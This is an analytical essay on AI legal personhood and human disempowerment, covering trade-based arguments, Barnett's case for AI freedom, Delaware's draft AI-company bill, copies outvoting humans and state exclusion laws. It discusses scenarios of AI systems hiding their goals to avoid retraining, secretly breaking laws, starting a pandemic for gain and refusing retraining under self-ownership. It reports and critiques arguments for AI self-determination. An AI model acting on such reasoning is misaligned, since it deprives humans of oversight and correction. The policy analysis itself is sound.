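Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to answer the concern that trade could end because humans have nothing left to sell. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI that was better than humans at everything could still gain by hiring them for some tasks.

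This shows that trade with humans could still be worth something to AI systems, but not that it would be worth more than the land, energy and computers that humans use. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour becomes worthless to AI systems, the safety benefit disappears once humans have sold their other resources.

The model also fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000, but trade would make both sides richer, so each could seize more from the other, and AI systems might become better at seizing it. The model treats all AI systems as one player, so it cannot represent cases where most of them prefer trade and a few do not.

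### Barnett's proposal to free AI systems

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bases a proposal on this reasoning. He expects the first capable agents with their own goals to be too weak to take over the world, but thinks they may try to escape or ask for more freedom. He suggests that humans seriously consider agreeing to such requests and granting these agents the rights to own themselves, hold property and make contracts, while keeping some controls. Barnett also has moral reasons for this, but his practical argument does not depend on them.

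Barnett's main argument is that an AI will hide its real goals if it expects humans to retrain it on discovering them, but has less reason to hide them if it can lawfully earn money to pursue them. Even an AI with human-level ability that wanted only to make paperclips would probably make more by buying materials than by stealing them and risking deactivation. He adds that if alignment turns out to be easy, humans will lose little under the policy, because aligned AIs can give their income to humans.

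Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is like preventing burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law allows, an AI that would gain by breaking it has a reason to look for a way to do so secretly. Byrnes imagines an AI that would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it works with. AI systems don't get sick, so even a 40% chance of getting caught might not deter it from starting one.

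Barnett answered that people with very different aims usually live together peacefully. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. Byrnes objected that a bargain with an AI that can start a pandemic is extortion, and that the AI could demand more five minutes later. He also thinks most humans obey rules because they care deeply about fitting in, a motive that AI systems may lack. Barnett thinks humans obey mainly because cheating usually fails.

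Another commenter seems right to trace the disagreement to whether AI abilities will develop gradually and across many systems, which would make it harder for the systems to combine against humans. Lawful income gives an AI a good alternative to crime if humans can catch most cheating, but otherwise the AI can take the income and cheat as well. Self-ownership would make that worse, because the AI could refuse retraining.

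### Losing power through lawful trade

Humans could also lose power even if they and AIs remain at peace. In *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), Josh Harlan argues that the real threat is AI systems quietly accumulating property, contracts and financial assets until they dominate the economy, rather than AI escaping human control. Salib and Goldstein's mechanism for peace allows this accumulation, because it lets an AI acquire computing power one unit at a time.

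Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. After about 30 years, the AI systems own half of all wealth. Nobody has broken a contract, and humans are more than twice as rich as when they started. But humans now influence far fewer decisions about what the economy produces, which is a step towards what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

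Wealth can also buy political influence. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) consider corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights, and argue that corporate rights have given capital outsized influence over politics.

One reply is that a powerful enough AI could take property and control of companies without any legal status. Salib and Goldstein agree that law may do little to restrain the strongest systems. A weaker system could conceal its role by having a human sign its contracts. But their proposal assumes that the law affects how moderately powerful systems behave. If courts and banks can encourage such a system to trade by honouring its contracts, they can also slow its accumulation of wealth by refusing to honour them. A legislature could try to do both by letting AI systems trade while taxing or capping what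 they own, although every limit would reduce what the systems gain from peace with humans.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

A more cautious approach gives the economic rights to a company and lets an AI run it. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, as the Future of Life Institute notes. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues for AI managers, but only in private and noncorporate firms. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI systems, partly so that courts could trace an AI's actions to a human owner.

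The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, describes a similar arrangement in detail. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which could have almost any lawful purpose except banking. An AI agent would manage the business and keep a signed record of its actions.

Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member, which could be a human or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. The member would have to:

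- put in enough cash to capitalise the company adequately, and add more when needed;
- act towards the company with loyalty and care;
- appoint a new AI manager within 30 days if the company lost its old one, and run the business in the meantime.

The member could also retrain the AI or dissolve the company at any time. The AIC could sue in its own name, but only the member could start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

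The member would not normally have to pay the company's debts. The member could lose this protection if the AIC had too little capital when the harm occurred, or if the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The member would also be liable if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

The duty to add capital could further weaken the liability shield. An AIC counts as adequately capitalised only if its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. A large court judgment could therefore oblige the member to put in more money, and creditors could enforce that obligation. Read literally, the duty would make the member pay for much of the harm, which is hard to reconcile with the clause saying that the member is not liable "by way of contribution or otherwise".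 A court would have to decide which provision prevailed.

At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would approve each application. Applicants would have to be Delaware entities and swear that they could terminate their AI agent. Each trial could last up to 24 months, and the AIC could deal only with other organisations, not individual consumers. The Secretary of State or a designee could suspend a trial immediately and order the company dissolved. The owner could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

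Delaware has not enacted any of this. The June draft has no sponsor or bill number. It was written for a legislature whose two-year term ended in 2026, so a vote in 2027 would need a new bill. Passing it would require a three-fifths vote in each house, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

### Is the AI company a slippery slope?

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, cite Delaware's plan as a warning. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including those of machine-run companies, are a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They say an AIC would in practice give its AI agent corporation-type rights.

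*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) describes how one right for AI systems would lead to another. Companies have acquired many person-like rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that ran a company would be able to use them. People also sympathise more easily with AI systems than with companies. AI systems can argue for rights of their own, and some would use each right they had to press for the next.

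The Delaware draft supports only part of this. The rights belong to the company, and the AI cannot sue to defend them or stop its owner from retraining it. The company must dissolve if it has no member, so an AI could not lawfully go on running it alone. The first step is therefore much smaller than granting rights to the AI.

But the draft does not prohibit political spending, so an AIC whose stated purpose covered it could fund a campaign that its AI manager chose. The draft also bars an AIC from owning another AIC directly, but no clause clearly stops it from owning an ordinary company that owns one. Several such layers could leave the human owner with little say in any decision, although the committee could reject such a structure during the trial.

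The later steps are harder to establish. Companies have had legal personhood for centuries without getting the vote, and legislators could permit AI-run companies while passing a law that denies personhood to the AI itself. Hoel's best reason to expect a different outcome is that an AI, unlike a company, might plead its own case in a way that moves people. That makes the slippery slope a plausible prediction about politics, but doesn't prove it.

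Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that AI systems be registered, and that courts be able to read their decisions, so that nobody can use an AI to escape liability. The Delaware draft already requires registration and signed records, but it doesn't ensure that a natural person is in control, because the member can be another company and the AI makes the everyday decisions. Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

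### Can the state dissolve 4,000 companies?

The strongest answer to Hoel and Aguirre is that a state can dissolve a corporate person. The Delaware General Assembly would keep the power to amend or repeal the AIC law for existing companies. A court could also dissolve an AIC that acted unlawfully or had too little capital. Officials would not have to weigh the company's right to exist, whereas Alexander and Simon would require them to weigh that right for an AI that was a natural person.

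But dissolving a company does not switch off its AI. Suppose each of the freight system's 4,000 copies runs its own company. If the state dissolves one, its remaining assets go to the owner, who could put the same model in charge of another company. If the state dissolves all 4,000, freight deliveries may stop, so officials might be very reluctant to do it even though the state would still have the legal power.

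It is also unclear who would pay for the damage. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can divide a business into many companies with very little capital each (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). If an owner splits a freight business into companies that hold $100,000 each, and one causes a $5 million accident, the victims may recover only 2% of their losses.

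Insurance could cover this if accidents were independent. Ten such accidents a year would cost $50 million, or $12,500 for each company. But the companies all use one model, and a single defect could make them all cause a $5 million accident at once. The total harm would be $20 billion, while the companies' combined capital is $400 million.

Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive is decisive, but under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells them to investors but must keep at least 5% of the risk. In the freight case, 5% of the unpaid $19.6 billion would be $980 million. Zucca thinks the developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of the unpaid loss, or the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

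Ordinary capital rules would not fix this either. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% solvency standard, which requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure expected once in 300 years could fall outside that standard, so a company that made it ten times rarer might still have to hold just as much capital.

Zucca proposes combining the liability of companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create. The Delaware draft sets capital requirements for each company separately and has no special liability rule for developers. Its requirement that applicants be able to terminate their AI agent would be more useful against a shared defect, because a regulator could order the owners to stop the model itself.

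## Votes, claims on resources and public support for AI rights

AI systems could displace humans even if they obey the law and wish humans well. Software is easy to copy, so if a democracy gave each AI system one vote, AI systems could outvote humans. They might also gain more well-being than humans from a given resource, which on some moral views would give them the stronger claim to it.

### When copies outnumber voters

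Suppose a country with 5 million human voters gives a vote to every AI system it recognises as a person, and counts each copy of a model as a person. If a company runs 6 million copies of one model, those copies would cast 55% of the votes. Because they all had the same training, they would probably agree on most questions and win most elections.

The company could change results with far fewer copies. If humans split 55% to 45% over a new tax, the losing side would be 500,000 votes short, and 500,001 copies could reverse the result. If each copy cost $10 a day to run, running them all on election day would cost about $5 million.

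None of the copies has to lie or break a law. Alexander and Caviola (2026) point out in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that mass-produced voters might concentrate power in the company that made them. A few humans would then gain power at the expense of the rest.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds. The simplest change is to deny AI systems the vote. There is precedent for this if they are treated as corporate persons, since companies already own property without voting. But if the copies were natural persons with interests as weighty as a human's, the country would be permanently excluding more than half its population from voting. Copies without a vote could also still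 influence politics in other ways, such as by running a campaign.

Another remedy is to count all copies of a model as one voter. The company could evade this rule by altering each copy slightly, so the law would have to define how different two copies must be to count as separate voters. If the test compared weights, a little extra training might be enough to create a new voter. Copies that had worked in different cities for years might pass a test of behaviour even if the company had not altered them to gain votes.

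In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest avoiding the problem with a rule under which anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. A person with 6 million duplicates would have about one six-millionth of a vote, as would each duplicate. Together they would have one vote, even if they came to differ. If the same rule covered companies, the copies they made would get no vote, because a company has none to share. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept some such limit on themselves if they could duplicate freely, so the rule need not discriminate against machines. In practice, each copy would have almost as little power as it would under a ban.

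### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They write that a digital mind could become one if it needed fewer resources to live than a human, thought thousands of times faster, felt pleasures that never fade, or had preferences that were very easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one.

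The same ratio would disrupt an ordinary welfare programme. Suppose the country pays each of its 5 million voters a basic income of $1,000 a month, just enough to live on, at a total cost of $5 billion a month. If a digital mind needs only a 120th as much, it can live on $8.33 a month.

| Digital minds that qualify | Equal monthly payment from $5 billion | Share of what a human needs |
|---|---|---|
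| None | $1,000 | 100% |
| 6 million | $455 | 45% |
| 595 million | $8.33 | 0.8% |

Paying according to benefit would be even worse for humans, because $1,000 would buy either one month of human life or ten years of digital life. The digital minds' work might enlarge the fund, but unlimited copying could use up any increase. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the country would have to favour humans, restrict copying, or both.

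Moral theories differ on who should get the resources once super-beneficiaries exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, would require humans to hand over everything and die out if they were no longer useful. Many deontological theories, which put duties and rights before total well-being, do not require this. Under them, giving away one's own property is generous but optional, and taking other people's is wrong. But these theories protect humans less when the resource is public money or unclaimed land.

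Contractarian theories, which base morality on terms that parties would agree to, can favour humans while humans have the stronger bargaining position, but would favour AI systems if they became stronger. Humans could also claim a right to put their own community first, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that someone's AI assistant may belong to their community more than a stranger on another continent does. They also warn that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression.

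On a person-affecting view, which recognises duties to existing people but no duty to create new ones, humans may have a duty not to build super-beneficiaries that would harm existing people. This view protects existing people only before the new minds are built, because once those minds exist, their interests count too.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two cases. One super-beneficiary might have a stronger claim than one human, or a billion ordinary digital minds might together have a stronger claim. The distinction matters for policy because limits on copying would address only the second case.

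Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, the human share would still be worth 100 times the world's total wealth today, but humans would have almost no economic influence.

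The harder problem is making the arrangement last when one side holds nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Human security would then depend on engineering those minds' preferences correctly.

### Obligations by design

Engineered preferences could also be used against humans. Sever Topan's *A World Without Violet* (*AI & Society*, 2026) imagines an AI system that suffers intensely whenever it perceives the colour violet. If the system has moral status, lavender fields and amethyst rings can now cause harm, and people seem to have a reason to get rid of them. Topan calls this "moral hijacking" and compares it to the breeding of pugs. Breeders have given pugs such short snouts that many struggle to breathe, and owners feel obliged to pay for surgery the dogs would not otherwise need.

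A commenter on Topan's summary suggested giving the AI a filter, as people would give glasses to a human who suffered from seeing a colour. Topan answered that the argument concerns cases with no such simple solution. For example, the AI might want to perceive its surroundings as they really are. Another commenter thought that only the creator should have to pay. That would remove much of the incentive, but Topan replied that anyone who benefits from the AI may share the duty of care.

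The creator might also benefit. The company with 6 million copies could design them to suffer whenever someone bought from a competitor, and then ask for protection on their behalf. Even if the preference were unreasonable, the suffering would be real. Retraining the copies might end it, but a strict right against alteration would forbid that. Moral hijacking is therefore a stronger objection to a right to keep one's preferences than to a right not to suffer.

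### Giving up power by consent

Lucius Caviola, who studies how people judge the moral status of AI, describes how humans might give up control voluntarily. He distinguishes "willing digital servants", which are content to be property, from "self-determining digital minds", which want to own themselves. People might build self-determining minds because they want companions that feel authentic, copies of dead relatives, or digital versions of themselves. If people come to see these minds as moral patients, they may feel obliged to pay them, let them refuse work, and eventually let them vote.

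Caviola is very unsure how plausible this is. He thinks it could end badly for humans even if the digital minds had exactly human values. He imagines a group of people who could have good lives only if society spent a trillion dollars on them. Society would help them up to a point, but it might then decide to phase the group out humanely. Digital minds could see humans in the same way. But they might keep humans around out of respect for their ancestors, out of loyalty to existing law, or because resources were abundant. Caviola raises the possibility of separate jurisdictions, in which humans govern Earth and digital minds govern the rest of the accessible universe.

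Matthew Barnett bases his practical case for freeing AI systems on trade. He also argues that losing power this way need not be bad. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and may live better than before. He compares this to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance as a class although many of its members prospered.

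In his moral argument, Barnett compares AI systems to children. Parents let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no reason to deny the same to an equally sophisticated mind because it runs on silicon. He also asks readers to imagine genetically engineered humans who exist only to serve their parents, and whose desires are rewritten if they want anything else. He thinks this would horrify most people, but that much work on AI alignment has the same aim. He accepts that people have far less experience of AI systems than of children, and that this justifies granting freedoms gradually.

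The decline of the aristocracy is a doubtful model for a peaceful shift of wealth to AI systems. A commenter objected that aristocrats lost ground because other people earned wages, whereas copying AI systems would push their wages down to the cost of running them. This makes such a shift less likely, but does not show that it would be wrong.

A deeper disagreement is over what has value. Barnett leans towards the view that preferences matter even without pleasure or pain. Fernandez and colleagues adopt a pathocentric view, which ties moral status to the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. On that view, if non-conscious systems ran the future, humans would have lost their influence and nobody would have benefited.

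Consent is also a weak safeguard, because a majority that voted to share power with AI systems would be deciding for the minority and for everyone born later, who might be unable to reverse the choice. In Bales's terms, Barnett's peaceful outcome disenfranchises humanity without incapacitating it. People who want good lives for humans could accept that outcome unless they also value human self-government for its own sake.

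### Too many rights or too few

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, doubts that people will know which of these outcomes they are choosing. In *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe*, on the Blog of the APA, he predicts that there will be AI systems that some people reasonably think deserve humanlike rights and others reasonably think deserve none. Theories of consciousness range from those on which nearly everything is conscious to those on which only humans and their closest relatives are. Moral theories also differ on whether deserving rights requires a capacity for suffering or for sophisticated reasoning.

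If society grants AI systems too few rights, deleting one could be close to murder, and owning one close to slavery. Granting too many sacrifices people for machines. In Schwitzgebel's example, a rescuer who can save either five humans or six robots with equal rights should save the robots, but if the robots have no moral worth, the five people die for nothing. He adds that robots might vote against human interests during a war or famine, and that a dangerous AI would be harder to manage if nobody could delete or confine it.

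Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose building only systems that clearly lack serious moral status or clearly have full moral status. Schwitzgebel does not expect anyone to follow this policy, because the range of disputed cases is huge and AI research is so useful. He is inclined to err towards granting rights.

The dilemma is less severe if society can grant rights separately. Saving a suspended system's data costs little and guards against the worst result of wrongly denying rights, which is permanently destroying a system that deserved them. Withholding the vote guards against the serious error of giving political power to systems that don't deserve it. A legislature can grant the vote later if withholding it proves wrong, but 6 million new voters could block any attempt to take their votes away. Schwitzgebel would answer that systems able to argue as equals will convince many people that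 animal-level protection is not enough. That is a prediction about public opinion, and surveys give some idea of current opinion.

### Support for protection and for votes

The Sentience Institute, a research group, ran a nationally representative survey of US adults in 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in total (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that 71% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", but only 38% favoured legal rights for them.

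The 38% were answering a question about sentient AI systems, which most respondents did not think existed. If believing that such systems exist were unrelated to supporting rights for them, only about 8% of adults would have held both views. The true overlap is probably larger, because people who see a mind in a chatbot are more likely to want rights for it. Moral concern for AI rose between the two years, but so did the sense that AI is a threat and support for banning sentience-related AI technologies. Growing sympathy could therefore lead to a ban rather than to rights.

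"Legal rights" might mean anything from protection against cruelty to the vote. A 2022 survey by de Graaf and colleagues found people more willing to give robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting and owning property. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of more than 500 US law professors in which just over 6% counted any AI systems as legal persons under current law.

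Experts expect the same gap to persist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such systems would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Asked to assume that the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040, respondents expected about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm within ten years, and about a third to support civil rights as well.

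Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so these figures may be too high. The median forecast was that digital minds' collective capacity for welfare would match that of a billion humans within five years. Most respondents doubted that individual super-beneficiaries would contribute much within ten years. If these forecasts are right, the number of copied digital minds will become a problem well before super-beneficiaries do.

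A third of citizens could not usually pass a law giving AI systems the vote, but AI systems could gain some rights without majority support. Caviola notes that a court could interpret an existing statute as covering some digital minds, and that the ruling might be hard to undo.

### The exclusion laws

Several US states have acted to prevent that. Alexander and Caviola count exclusion bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho passed the first law in 2022, North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee had joined them by September 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, as Tony Rost reports in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. In September, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky announced another bill, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed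 Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

All four enacted laws bar AI systems from legal personhood, and Idaho's also bars animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Newer bills go further. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and bar them from marriage. *Ohio House Bill 469* contains a similar declaration. Bills of this kind would also bar AI systems from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

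Sponsors give various reasons, and human disempowerment is rarely the main one. The early bills were largely a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural features. Ohio's sponsor appeals to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. Other sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that legal experts share this worry. The closest case to a concern about disempowerment is North Dakota's law, which grew out of fears that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023).

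Alexander and Caviola accept that AI systems might use legal rights to accumulate wealth and power, but they think the bills are premature. They argue that an AI agent with property could have something to lose by breaking the law, and that a court could punish it by cutting off its computing power. They also suggest that voting might teach AI agents civic norms, though testing this by letting them vote seems risky. They would prefer narrower bans, for instance on AI voting, AI access to bank accounts or marriage between humans and AI, along with small trials of limited legal status.

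Rost makes the related complaint that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review. He proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

An exclusion law reduces the chance that a state judge will create AI rights by accident, but it does less to block other routes to power. The enacted laws do not settle whether an AI may run a company, so an arrangement like Delaware's proposed AI company could remain possible. They also do not stop an AI from using a human to hold its assets, and they do not make a misaligned system safer.

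Exclusion laws are also weakest in the case that worries Caviola, where the public wants AI systems to have rights, because a majority large enough to grant those rights could first repeal the law. The possibility of repeal also weakens the objection that these laws close off options permanently, although repeal takes time and a legislature may be slow to reopen the question. A law that banned only AI voting would prevent the 6 million copies from taking over the country's elections, while still allowing tests of whether contracts or protection from cruelty make AI systems safer.
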